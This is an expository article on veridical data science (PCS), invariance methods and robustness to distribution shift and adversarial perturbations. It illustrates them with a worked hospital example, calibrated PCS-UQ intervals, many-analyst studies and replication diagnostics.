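# Veridical Data Science and Invariance as Routes to Robustness under Distribution Shift and Adversarial Perturbation

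## What can change between the data and its use

Veridical (truthful) data science is an approach to data analysis that the statistician Bin Yu and her collaborators have developed over the past decade. It requires a finding to yield predictions that the analyst can check against reality (predictability), to be computable with the resources at hand (computability), and to stay much the same when someone varies the data, the model or the analyst's own choices (stability). The approach is usually called PCS, after these three requirements. Invariance methods are a separate family of techniques from statistics and machine learning, used to find relationships that are the same across several sources of data, such as hospitals or countries.

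Veridical data science and invariance both deal with results that fit the data at hand but fail later, because the new cases come from a different population (distribution shift) or because somebody has tampered with the inputs (an adversarial perturbation). *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes medical examples. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays used incidental marks, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A system for diabetic eye disease did as well as certified ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. Noise too faint for a person to see can make a model label harmless moles as malignant with high confidence.

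### Predictors, expected error and environments

A predictor is a rule $f$ that takes the recorded facts about a case, its features $X$, and returns a guess $f(X)$ at an outcome $Y$. A loss function puts a number on each miss; squared loss, for instance, is $(Y - f(X))^2$. The average loss over a whole population is the predictor's expected error, or risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

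Data on the whole population are not available, so ordinary training chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and least-squares regression is a familiar example. ERM works well when future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. The usual check, scoring the rule on data held back from training, relies on the same assumption. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) therefore distinguish internal from external validity. Held-out data from the same time and conditions help assess internal validity. External validity concerns questions such as whether a model trained on residents of one city works in another, and only data gathered under different conditions address it directly.

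An environment is one setting in which somebody collects data, such as a hospital, a country or a period, with its own probability distribution. A predictor $f$ therefore has a separate risk $R_k(f)$ in each environment $k$. The record of which environment each example came from is easily lost. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the NIST handwriting data, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled these digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which made the two sets more alike but removed the information about what varied from writer to writer.

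The environments in the data are also rarely the ones that matter. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the observed environments from a larger set in which the predictor will have to work, for example ten countries versus all countries, or the economy up to today versus the future economy. The predictor needs low risk across the larger set, including on data that do not exist yet. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that nobody can minimise the worst case over all possible environments from a finite number of them without restricting how environments may differ. Causal models are one way to express such a restriction.

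### Causes, effects and three hospitals

A structural causal model is a set of assignments, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged, and every intervention creates a new environment.

Take the severity $Y$ of an illness in hospital patients:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + n.$$

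$X_1$ is a cause of the illness, such as the dose of a toxin, and $X_2$ is a lab reading affected by the illness. The noise $e$ has variance 1 at every hospital, but the noise $n$ in the lab reading has a variance $v$ that differs by hospital. All variables have mean zero, and $X_1$, $e$ and $n$ are independent. Hospital A has $\mathrm{Var}(X_1)=1$ and $v=0.1$, and hospital B has $\mathrm{Var}(X_1)=4$ and $v=0.3$. Each supplies half the training data. A new hospital with a much worse analyser has $v=10$.

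Lowering a patient's $X_1$ reduces the severity, but recalibrating the analyser changes $X_2$ without changing the severity. $X_2$ is still very useful for prediction because it reflects $e$, the part of the severity that $X_1$ does not explain.

Least squares on the pooled data exploits this. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $e + n$, so the regression only has to decide what share $w$ of that difference to add to $X_1$. The best share is $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(\mathrm{Var}(e)+\mathrm{Var}(n)) = 1/(1+v)$. Pooled over A and B, $v$ averages 0.2, which gives $w = 0.833$ and

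$$\hat{Y} = 0.167\,X_1 + 0.833\,X_2.$$

The remaining error is $(1-w)e - wn$. Its expected square is $(1-w)^2 + w^2 v$, or about $0.028 + 0.694v$, which does not depend on the variance of $X_1$. Predicting with $X_1$ alone instead leaves only the error $e$.

| Expected squared error | Pooled least squares | $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A ($v=0.1$) | 0.10 | 1 |
| Hospital B ($v=0.3$) | 0.24 | 1 |
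| A and B pooled | 0.17 | 1 |
| New hospital ($v=10$) | 6.97 | 1 |

The pooled rule predicts better than $X_1$ alone wherever $v$ is below 1.4. In the new hospital, where $v$ is 10, it predicts much worse than $X_1$ alone, which is close to the best available there. Even an analyst who knew $v$ could only reduce a linear rule's error to 0.91.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the same chain from cause to outcome to effect, except that they vary the noise in $Y$. Again, among regressions that use at least one feature, only the regression on $X_1$ alone has coefficients that do not depend on the environment. They allow interventions to change $X_1$ and $X_2$ in almost any way, but the mean of $Y$ given its direct causes must stay the same. The causal feature is therefore safe only against changes that leave the causal mechanism alone. Suppose a new treatment halves the effect of $X_1$, so that $Y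 \leftarrow 0.5X_1 + e$. In hospital B, the error of the regression on $X_1$ alone then doubles to 2, while the error of the pooled rule rises only from 0.24 to 0.26, because the lab reading still tracks how ill the patient is.

### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the distribution of the outcome given the features stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons, and calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the features cause the outcome. Between hospitals A and B, the variance of $X_1$ quadruples but severity depends on it as before, so $X_1$ undergoes a covariate shift. This does not make the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ less accurate, because the rule and the true relationship are both straight lines. If the relationship had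 bent outside the range common in A, a line fitted to data from A would have missed the bend.

Correlation shift is a change in the link between a feature and the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with photographs of cows, mostly taken on green pasture, and camels, mostly taken in deserts. A network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, and then fail on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature, one whose relationship to the label should hold in every environment. The landscape is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data through a link that can change. In the hospital example, $X_2$ is the spurious feature, even though it is a lab test that measures the illness itself. Regressing severity on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.95 in A and 0.94 in B, but 0.33 in the new hospital if $X_1$ varies there as much as it does in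 B. The coefficients in A and B are so close that an analyst with only those two hospitals could easily take the coefficient for a constant.

Diversity shift is the arrival of feature values that never occurred in training, as when Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe images changing in style from cartoon to sketch. The formal definitions come from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They take the features $z$ that do not cause the label, and write $p$ for probabilities in the training environment and $q$ for those in the test environment. Let $\mathcal{S}$ hold the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

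$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. If all training images are cartoons and all test images are sketches, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0. Suppose instead that half the images in each environment show pasture and half show desert. Cows appear in 90% of pasture images and 10% of desert images in training, and these percentages are swapped in the test. Then $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8.

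Real shifts need not be visible. ImageNet-V2, a variant of the ImageNet photograph collection, looks practically the same as the original, but networks do worse on it. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

The definition of diversity shift usually requires that the process linking features to outcome has not changed. Training data cannot confirm this. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that where the new data contain feature values outside the range of the old, the old distribution of the outcome given those values is arbitrary, so the amount by which it "changed" has no definite value. The paper instead uses a method called optimal transport to pair each new case with training cases close to it. The resulting measure of change can be estimated from data, but it compares outcomes at nearby feature values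 rather than at the same ones.

A model's predictions in such a gap come from the shape its designers gave it. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed connected regions from the interior of 40 regression datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them in those regions. A model made of smooth curves, one for each feature and each pair of features, lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a strong method built from decision trees (bootstrap p = 0.006). Smoothness was a good assumption for those datasets, though the test doesn't guarantee that it will be for others.

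### Changes to a single input

Distribution shift happens to a population. An adversarial perturbation happens to one input, and an opponent picks it to make the model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes $\delta$, for example all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. They then look for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

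$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss. Training towards this goal is adversarial training. If the only allowed change is no change, the formula turns back into ordinary risk minimisation. The maximum sits inside the average, so every input gets its own worst change. With environments it sits outside: one bad hospital is bad for all its patients at once. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed change that anyone tried or ruled out.

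Xin and colleagues attribute both problems to deep networks' failure to learn the essential causal associations. The hospital example gives some reason for caution about how far this explanation extends. Falsifying a patient's $X_2$ by one unit moves the pooled rule's prediction by 0.833 and does not affect the causal rule, which uses only $X_1$. Falsifying $X_1$ by one unit moves the causal rule's prediction by one unit and the pooled rule's by 0.167. An opponent who can falsify both values by one unit can move either prediction by exactly one unit. Using only the cause therefore protects against a faulty analyser but gives no general protection against tampering.

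### Target, perturbation set and summary

These problems share one form. Someone chooses a target quantity that should stay stable, a perturbation set (the changes under which it must stay stable), and a way to reduce the resulting values to a verdict. Yu and Kumbier define stability in these terms. Freiesleben and Grote reach nearly the same definition from the philosophy of science and add a tolerance, which is how much the target can change and still be acceptable for the application.

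| | Target | Perturbation set | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Any result the analyst wants to report | Other data, cleaning procedures and models that a competent analyst could defend | Often a spread, such as the 10th to 90th percentile |
| Invariance methods | The link between outcome and chosen features, or the risk | Environments, including unseen ones that obey a causal restriction | No change at all, or the worst environment |
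| Adversarial training | The loss on an input | Changes to that input up to a fixed size | Worst change for each input, averaged over inputs |

PCS has the widest perturbation set because it includes judgment calls, which are defensible choices that another competent analyst might make differently. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) mention using the UK Biobank's data instead of Japan's, or random forests instead of gradient boosting. Adversarial training has the narrowest set and searches it most intensively.

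How errors are summarised over the set of environments matters as much as the choice of set. The average error can be low even when a predictor fails badly in a few environments. Minimising the worst-case risk, the largest expected error over the set, prevents such failures from being averaged away. When the set consists of distributions, this is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Eastwood and colleagues object that worst cases are rare and that guarding against them makes predictors too conservative. They treat environments as random draws, say from all the hospitals that might adopt a model, and minimise a quantile, the error that a predictor stays below in a share $\alpha$ of environments. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median.

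Suppose that 5% of hospitals resemble the new one and the rest split evenly between A and B. The pooled rule then has an average error of 0.51, while $X_1$ alone has an error of 1 in every hospital. The pooled rule's error is 0.24 at the 90th percentile, but 6.97 at the 99th percentile and in the worst case. Its average error would also exceed 1 if more than about 12% of hospitals resembled the new one. An analyst who picks the pooled rule over $X_1$ alone therefore gets a sixth of the error in places like A and B but risks seven times the error elsewhere. The analyst cannot learn from the records of A and B how common hospitals like the new one are, or whether an analyser that noisy exists at all.

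## Stability under perturbed data, models and human choices

An analyst can use the records of hospitals A and B to learn how much a result depends on those particular patients and on choices a colleague might have made differently, but not to learn what other hospitals are like. Bin Yu argued for such checks in her 2012 Tukey Lecture, which became the paper *Stability* (2013). In her account, a reproducible result must at least hold under reasonable changes to the data and to the method or model.

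The background was the replication crisis. Researchers at the drug companies Amgen and Bayer had replicated only 11 to 25% of major findings in preclinical cancer research, as Rewolinski and Yu recall. Chance in the choice of samples explains some of these failures, and statisticians have standard tools for it. Failures can also come from decisions made during the analysis, which are harder to see. In a 2020 lecture at UC Davis, Yu gave the example of an economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that linked high public debt to slow growth. Supporters of austerity in Britain and the rest of Europe relied on it. The economists Herndon, Ash and Pollin redid the analysis and found selective exclusion of data, coding errors and an unconventional weighting. The conclusion no longer held after they corrected these problems. The exclusion and weighting, unlike the coding errors, were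 judgment calls, and an ordinary standard error does not account for them.

Yu and Kumbier (2020) extended stability from the choice of model to the whole analysis and combined it with prediction and computation. Yu and Rebecca Barter then wrote a textbook, *Veridical Data Science* (2024), and Rewolinski and Yu (2025) condensed the framework into a step-by-step workflow. Other researchers have built the framework's principles into *VDSAgents* (2025), a system of AI agents.

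### Predictability, computability and stability

An analysis produces mathematical results, such as a coefficient or a list of important genes, that may not describe anything outside the model. Yu and Kumbier therefore propose testing the model's predictions on cases not used to fit it. If the predictions are wrong, the analyst has a reason to repair or reject the model before interpreting it. They draw on Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability and on the statistician David Freedman, who argued that conclusions from a model are unreliable if nobody has tested its predictions against reality. When there is no outcome to predict, as when sorting patients into groups, Rewolinski and Yu accept other reality checks, such as whether the same groups reappear in held-out data or fit what specialists already know.

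Yu and Kumbier mostly use computability in a narrow sense, to mean that an algorithm can finish with the time and memory available. There are about 3.9 million possible four-way interactions among 100 genes, so a biologist has to restrict the search and should explain the restriction. Stability checks increase the computation further. Running eight algorithms on 1,000 resamples of each of four cleaned versions of the data requires 32,000 model fits. In a broader sense, computability also covers simulation, in which the analyst generates artificial data that resemble the real data but have a known answer, and checks whether the method recovers it.

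A result is stable if it stays acceptably consistent under perturbations that are well justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data came about. Rewolinski and Yu want stability checked at every stage, from framing the question to choosing the charts. Their running example is a set of records on children with head injuries from 25 emergency departments. Doctors hope to identify children at almost no risk of serious brain injury and spare them a CT scan and its radiation. The code 92 means "not applicable", so a child with no injury above the collarbones has a 92 in all six fields for the location of such an injury. Other fields are blank, probably because someone in a busy emergency room forgot to fill them in, and the analyst must decide how to handle them.

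Rewolinski and Yu recommend keeping several cleaned versions of the data and carrying each through the whole analysis. In a class at Berkeley, differences in cleaning caused about as much uncertainty in predictions as resampling the patients did. The analyst also records the reason for each decision in a notebook with the code and charts. Some fields require researchers to commit to an analysis before they see the data. PCS lets them explore freely but then requires evidence that a pattern persists under other cleaning choices and in resampled data.

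### From a target to an interval

Yu and Kumbier put the target, the perturbation set and the summary into symbols. The target $T(D,\lambda)$ is the result of interest, computed from data $D$ with a model or algorithm $\lambda$. It can be one patient's predicted severity, a coefficient, or the set of features that a method selects. The analyst then lists alternative datasets $\mathcal{D}$ and alternative models $\Lambda$ and computes the target for every combination:

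$$\{T(D,\lambda) : D\in\mathcal{D},\ \lambda\in\Lambda\}.$$

Finally, a stability metric $s(T;\mathcal{D},\Lambda)$ summarizes this collection, for example as a range or as the share of datasets in which a method selects a given feature.

Each dataset in $\mathcal{D}$ should be one that could plausibly have arisen instead of the observed data. The bootstrap creates datasets that could have arisen from a different random sample by drawing patients from the existing sample at random with replacement, provided that the patients are roughly independent draws from one population. Handling missing values in a second defensible way creates a dataset that could have arisen from different cleaning choices. The set $\Lambda$ might contain a random forest and a linear regression, or one neural network trained from several random starting points. If $\Lambda$ contains a single method and $\mathcal{D}$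 contains only bootstrap samples, the procedure gives an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval.

Yu and Kumbier call the collection of results a distribution, but it has no probabilities unless the analyst assigns them. Its percentiles therefore depend on how many near-copies of a model the analyst includes. Adding three more variants of linear regression pulls the interval towards linear regression's result, even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

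Their inference procedure has four steps: formulate the problem, screen the models, recompute the target and report an interval. Suppose a doctor wants to predict the severity $Y$ for a patient with $X_1=1$ and a lab reading of $X_2=3$. That prediction is the target. The candidate models are least-squares regressions on both features, on $X_2$ alone and on $X_1$ alone. The analyst trains each on hospital A, on hospital B and on both together. Assume both hospitals have enough patients that bootstrapping would change very little.

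Screening keeps only the models whose error on held-out data is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Lambda^* = \{\lambda\in\Lambda : \ell(h(\lambda),x,y) < \tau\},$$

where $h(\lambda)$ is the fitted predictor and $\ell$ its prediction error. Yu and Kumbier suggest setting the threshold by a baseline that the field accepts, by keeping the best $k$ models, or by keeping those about as accurate as the best one. With $\tau=0.5$, the regression on $X_1$ alone drops out.

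| Model | Held-out error, A and B | Prediction, trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.17 | 2.82 | 2.54 | 2.67 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.19 | 2.86 | 2.83 | 2.84 |
| $X_1$ alone (screened out) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two remaining models give six predictions, and the analyst reports the interval from 2.54 to 2.86. This interval is sensible for a patient in hospital A or B, but in the new hospital, with its bad analyser, the best linear prediction for the same patient is 1.18. The screening step removed the only model that would have come close to that value, and that model was also the only one to give the same prediction whatever the training data. Under PCS, the analyst screens models for predictive accuracy on the available data before assessing their stability, and in A and B the models that use the lab reading predict best.

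A wider set of perturbations would have exposed the problem. If the two surviving models are trained on records from the new hospital, they predict 1.18 and 1.00 (assuming $X_1$ varies there as much as in B), and the interval then runs from 1.00 to 2.86. Without those records, an analyst who suspected that some analysers are poor could have got the same result by adding artificial noise to the readings from B. PCS permits this perturbation, but the analyst has to think of including it.

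Models can also agree because they share an artefact of their design. Yu's 2020 lecture described a study of 71 neurons in V4, a region of the visual cortex. Her group predicted the neurons' activity with 18 models built from three image-recognition networks, and used each model to generate an image that should excite a given neuron strongly. For one neuron, these images showed curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to curves. The curves were also regularly spaced, but Yu attributed the spacing to the size of the networks' convolution filters, the small windows through which they scan an image.

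### Calibrated prediction intervals

The interval from 2.54 to 2.86 measures disagreement among analyses. The patient's actual severity can easily fall outside it, because severity also varies for reasons that none of the models captures. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, therefore stretch such intervals until they contain the actual outcome at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification.)

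They begin by ranking candidate algorithms on a validation set and keeping the best few, then refit these on, say, 1,000 bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample leaves out a little over a third of the cases, so for every case there are several hundred fitted models that never saw it. Let $m_i$ be the median of those models' predictions for case $i$, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ the 5th and 95th percentiles. The calibrated interval is

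$$\big[\,m_i-\gamma\,(m_i-l_i),\;\; m_i+\gamma\,(u_i-m_i)\,\big],$$

with a single factor $\gamma$ for all cases, set so that 90% of the known outcomes fall inside. A new case gets the same treatment, with predictions from all the fitted models.

Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives wider intervals to patients whose predictions vary more across the fitted models. For example, two patients might both have a median prediction of 2.7, with predictions from 2.6 to 2.8 for one and from 2.4 to 3.0 for the other. If $\gamma$ is 6, their intervals become 2.1 to 3.3 and 0.9 to 4.5. Split conformal inference, the usual alternative, fits a model on one half of the data and uses its errors on the other half to find one margin, which it adds on both sides of every prediction. It would therefore give both patients intervals of the same width.

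Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on 17 regression datasets, chosen to have no missing values, on subjects such as house prices, concrete and Parkinson's disease. The datasets had between 768 and 53,940 cases. The candidates were eight algorithms, four of them forms of linear regression. The baselines were split conformal inference, a Studentized version that adjusts the margin to the expected size of the error, and a majority vote over the intervals of all eight models. Over ten random splits into training and test data, PCS and the conformal methods reached the 90% target on every dataset, so they can be compared by the width of their intervals.

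The PCS intervals were on average about 20% narrower than the conformal ones, even though the comparison used the conformal variants that turned out narrowest on the test data, which a user could not have identified beforehand.

The methods also differed in subgroup coverage. One test on Miami house sales measured coverage separately for houses above and below 2,850 square feet. Split conformal inference and the majority vote missed the target in subgroups. PCS and the Studentized method adapted their interval widths and met it, and the PCS intervals were narrower. The other 16 datasets gave similar results. Replacing the multiplication in PCS with a fixed margin made subgroup coverage worse.

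These experiments test only part of what PCS is meant to cover. Agarwal and colleagues left data cleaning and other judgment calls for future work. Model choice also plays only a small part. The paper's procedure keeps three algorithms and then picks whichever combination gives the narrowest calibrated intervals. Yu (2025), in *Veridical Data Science Towards Trustworthy AI*, a lecture at the University of Waterloo, listed only the single best algorithm with 1,000 bootstraps. With one algorithm, all the spread comes from resampling the cases, not from disagreement between methods.

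For classification, the method returns a set of possible labels instead of an interval, and on six datasets the sets were over 20% smaller than those of conformal methods. Large neural networks are harder because retraining them takes so much computation. On one of three image benchmarks that Yu presented, the full bootstrap took 350 minutes and gave sets of 3.7 labels on average, while the best conformal method took 2 minutes and gave sets of 6.5. Adding random noise to the weights of a single trained network, instead of retraining it, took 3 minutes and gave sets of 4.2 labels, which is most of the reduction in set size for one more minute than the conformal method.

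Disagreement among models is also an imperfect measure of how much outcomes vary. Yu described a later method, CLEAR, that combines PCS-UQ with quantile regression, which estimates the spread of outcomes directly. Its intervals were narrower by about another 15%.

None of these intervals is guaranteed to keep its coverage in a different population. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a modified form of their procedure reaches its target coverage if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Yu's practical condition is that the validation data are a good proxy for future data. In the hospital example, suppose all the noise is normally distributed and an analyst puts a fixed margin around the pooled rule, as split conformal inference does. A margin of 0.67 on each side covers 90% of patients from A and B together (97% in A and 83% in B),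 but 20% in the new hospital. PCS-UQ would do better there because its intervals widen for patients with unusual readings, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage either.

### Other populations and opponents

PCS treats distribution shift and adversarial inputs as data perturbations. Yu's 2020 lecture lists recent kinds of perturbation, including data from different environments, adversarial attacks on deep learning, synthetic data and the privacy protections of the 2020 US census. Yu and Kumbier also observe that causal inference often relies on stability assumptions, namely that certain conditional distributions stay the same under different conditions.

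In the PCS framework, stability is a broader term than robustness as statisticians have traditionally used the word. Work on robust statistics examines how well a method performs over a range of distributions. A robust estimate of an average, for example, should stay accurate if extreme values are more common than the bell curve implies. Stability also covers how results respond to changes in data cleaning, problem formulation and the choice of algorithm. This wider scope does not bring a stronger guarantee, because a PCS analysis covers only the perturbations that the analyst ran, whereas a robustness theorem covers every distribution in a stated set.

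The evidence PCS gives about distribution shift therefore depends heavily on what is in $\mathcal{D}$. If the analyst has data from five countries, training on each in turn is a PCS perturbation and gives some evidence about a sixth. Bootstrap samples of data from a single hospital reflect only variation within that hospital, however many are drawn. PCS has no theorem that extends the result to unseen environments, but invariance methods can supply one under assumptions about how environments differ.

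PCS perturbations are less suited to studying adversarial inputs. Each one represents something that could have happened when the data were produced, and the analyst usually summarises many of them by a range or a percentile, whereas an opponent looks for the worst change. Suppose a linear score has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and every input moves up or down by one unit. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by about 0.3, but an opponent who chooses every direction to push the score the same way moves it by 10. The analyst could repeat the random test millions of times without seeing a change close to 10, and would report that the score is stable. To learn about attacks, the analyst has to include an attack algorithm in the perturbation set and report the worst case.

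In their only sentence on defences, Yu and Kumbier write that generative adversarial networks (GANs) use synthetic adversarial examples to retrain networks and make predictions more robust. This describes adversarial training better than it describes GANs. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training improves the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart, usually with the goal of producing realistic images. Adversarial training needs no generator. The trainer alters real images within a size limit, keeps their original labels, and trains the classifier on them. Both procedures set a minimisation against a maximisation, but an ordinary GAN has no limit on how far an image may move from an original and no label to preserve, and training one does not make a separate classifier resistant to tampering.

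### Who chooses the perturbations

The result of a PCS stability analysis depends on which perturbations the analyst considers reasonable, and no formula settles that. Two analysts of the hospital data could reach opposite conclusions from choices that each could defend to a reviewer. One might argue that accredited laboratories keep their analysers within narrow limits, use only A and B, and report a stable prediction between 2.54 and 2.86. The other might recall a faulty machine, add noise to the readings, and report that the prediction is unstable.

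Conversely, requiring stability under too many perturbations can rule out real effects. If a real effect has an independent 95% chance of showing up under each perturbation, it will show up under all of 20 perturbations 36% of the time, and under all of 50 only 8% of the time. Actual perturbations overlap a great deal, so the loss would be smaller, but each added perturbation would still tend to increase it. Yu conceded in the 2020 lecture that an analyst who insisted on stability under too many perturbations would end up with null results.

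Yu and Kumbier accept that the choices are subjective but reply that traditional statistics has the same problem. A confidence interval also rests on a perturbation, which is fresh sampling from an assumed probability distribution, and analysts often do little to justify the assumption. PCS requires analysts to argue for each perturbation in the publication and accompanying notebook, so that readers can dispute it and work out which perturbations suit a given field or type of data. Yu calls the framework "necessarily vague" because it has to leave room for knowledge of the subject.

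The comparison with traditional statistics is fair, but documentation solves only part of the problem. It lets readers see when the analyst used an unreasonable perturbation, but it won't include a reasonable one that the analyst never thought of, and only readers who know the subject well will notice the omission. An analyst who wants a positive result can also run many bootstraps, document them perfectly and avoid the one perturbation that would weaken the result.

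Combining the results also takes judgment. Yu advises keeping anything that any screened model finds early in a project, and later requiring agreement, taking a weighted average or letting the majority decide. Under a majority rule, the effect with a 95% chance of being found under each perturbation would almost never be lost, however long the list, but more false findings would also get through. Yu and Kumbier warn that trying new targets until one looks stable can overfit the data, and suggest choosing stable targets on the training data and then evaluating them on held-out data.

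The best evidence that such choices can work in practice comes from follow-up experiments. Yu's group and collaborators at Stanford used a PCS-guided method to identify genes that drive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. They then tested five recommendations by silencing genes in the laboratory, and four held up. Five is a small sample, and most of the framework's successes come from the group that developed it, in biomedical projects with close collaborators.

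*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2017) argues that the words "objective" and "subjective" do little good in debates about statistics. It proposes replacing objectivity with more specific virtues, including transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. The paper predates PCS, but its list helps show what PCS offers. Documentation supports transparency, and the prediction check supports correspondence to reality. Consensus and impartiality depend on who picks the perturbations, and a single team can document its work thoroughly without achieving either.

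*Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, raises a different doubt. Without naming PCS, it warns that estimates of localised effects are usually very noisy and that inference without theory is unlikely to give stable estimates. If so, a stability check will often show that an estimate is unstable without giving the analyst a replacement. The post recommends modelling the mechanism and measuring intermediate steps, such as the size of a tumour instead of only whether a cancer drug succeeded. PCS allows this, since simulations from a mechanistic model count as data perturbations, but an analyst can rank off-the-shelf algorithms by prediction error without modelling a mechanism. In the hospital example, the useful intermediate measurement would be of the analysers themselves, which the hospitals could get by sending the same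 blood sample to every laboratory.

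## How far conclusions move when analysts, populations or AI agents change

Several groups have measured how much results change, usually by fixing most of an analysis and varying one part, such as the person who cleans the data, the population it comes from, or the AI system that carries out the entire analysis.

### Different analysts, same data

In the spring of 2025, 57 graduate students at Berkeley cleaned the head-injury records, which cover more than 43,000 children and 125 variables. They all had the same documentation and advice from a paediatric emergency doctor. Nineteen let Rewolinski and Yu use their results. Some had kept fewer than 20% of the variables, and others had dropped nearly a third of the children. They had to decide, for example, how to handle a coma score that should equal the sum of three subscores but did not for some children.

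Rewolinski and Yu applied one published decision rule to all 19 versions of the data. The rule recommends a CT scan for children with an altered mental state or signs of certain skull fractures, and every student had kept the variables it needs. The false negative rate, or how often the rule misses a serious injury, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. Since the rule never changed, the differences came from which children remained in the data and how the students had filled in or corrected their entries. A false negative rate of 0.05% would require at least 2,000 seriously injured children, which is implausible in records of mostly mild injuries, so these figures may be shares of all patients or proportions mislabelled as percentages. In either case, the highest is more than seven times the lowest.

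For comparison, Rewolinski and Yu drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's data. The rate varied more between students than among any one student's bootstrap samples, although a few outlying students account for part of this. They then fitted a logistic regression to each version of the data, so that the choice of variables also mattered. A scan was recommended when the model's predicted risk of serious injury exceeded 1 in 313, the estimated chance that a head CT eventually gives a child cancer. The interquartile range across students was wider than the bootstrap range for 14 of the 19 datasets.

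These were students doing a class project, but experienced researchers also disagree. In the best-known case, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players (recounted in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. This split somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two teams with nearly equal estimates can land on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But Breznau and colleagues found that the estimates themselves varied substantially among 73 teams studying one question about immigration policy. The analysts' prior beliefs had little to do with their results in either study.

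Rewolinski and Yu cite similar recent findings from ecology and social science. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Huntington-Klein and colleagues that attributed many of the differences between teams to data preparation and cleaning. This finding is consistent with the Berkeley result and supports the PCS advice to keep several cleaned versions of the data.

### Different populations

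A large project repeated 100 psychology studies, and its organisers judged only 39 of the replications successful. When a replication fails, researchers on either side often suggest that its participants differed from those in the original study. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) worked out how to test that explanation when both studies have published their data on individual participants.

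One way to analyze the gap between an original study's effect and a replication's is to weight the replication's participants so that, as a group, they match the original participants in characteristics such as average age or the share of women. The amount by which the gap shrinks under these weights is the part due to covariate shift. The next step is to also match how participants responded on intermediate variables, such as mood after a film clip meant to cheer them up. Whatever gap remains, after allowing for chance and publication bias, comes from things nobody measured.

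| Experiment | Original effect | Effect in replication | Gap closed by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements and memory of a filmed car crash (82 and 120 people) | 1.14 fewer correct answers | 0.09 fewer | Little or none |
| Comedy clip and the value people put on delayed payments (69 and 168) | About $3 higher | 6 cents lower | None |
| Question about accuracy and the sharing of Covid headlines (856 and 1,583) | 0.034 | 0.015 | Almost none |

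The team that repeated the eye-movement experiment suspected that depression explained why its results differed from the original's. More than 13% of its participants had moderate or severe depression scores, compared with none in the original. But matching participants on depression, age, sex and other measures made almost no difference to the results. A cultural difference between the Dutch and American students does not easily explain the gap either, because another replication, in the Netherlands, also found little or no effect.

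In the second experiment, the replicators blamed the comedy clip, which had not improved their participants' mood. Matching on mood did not help explain the gap either, and publication bias and chance could account for all of it. The third experiment is less clear. The outcome in the last row is how much the question improved people's preference for sharing true headlines over false ones. Matching roughly halved the gap for true headlines and for false headlines separately, but the two changes cancelled when Jin and colleagues took the difference. Neither change was statistically significant.

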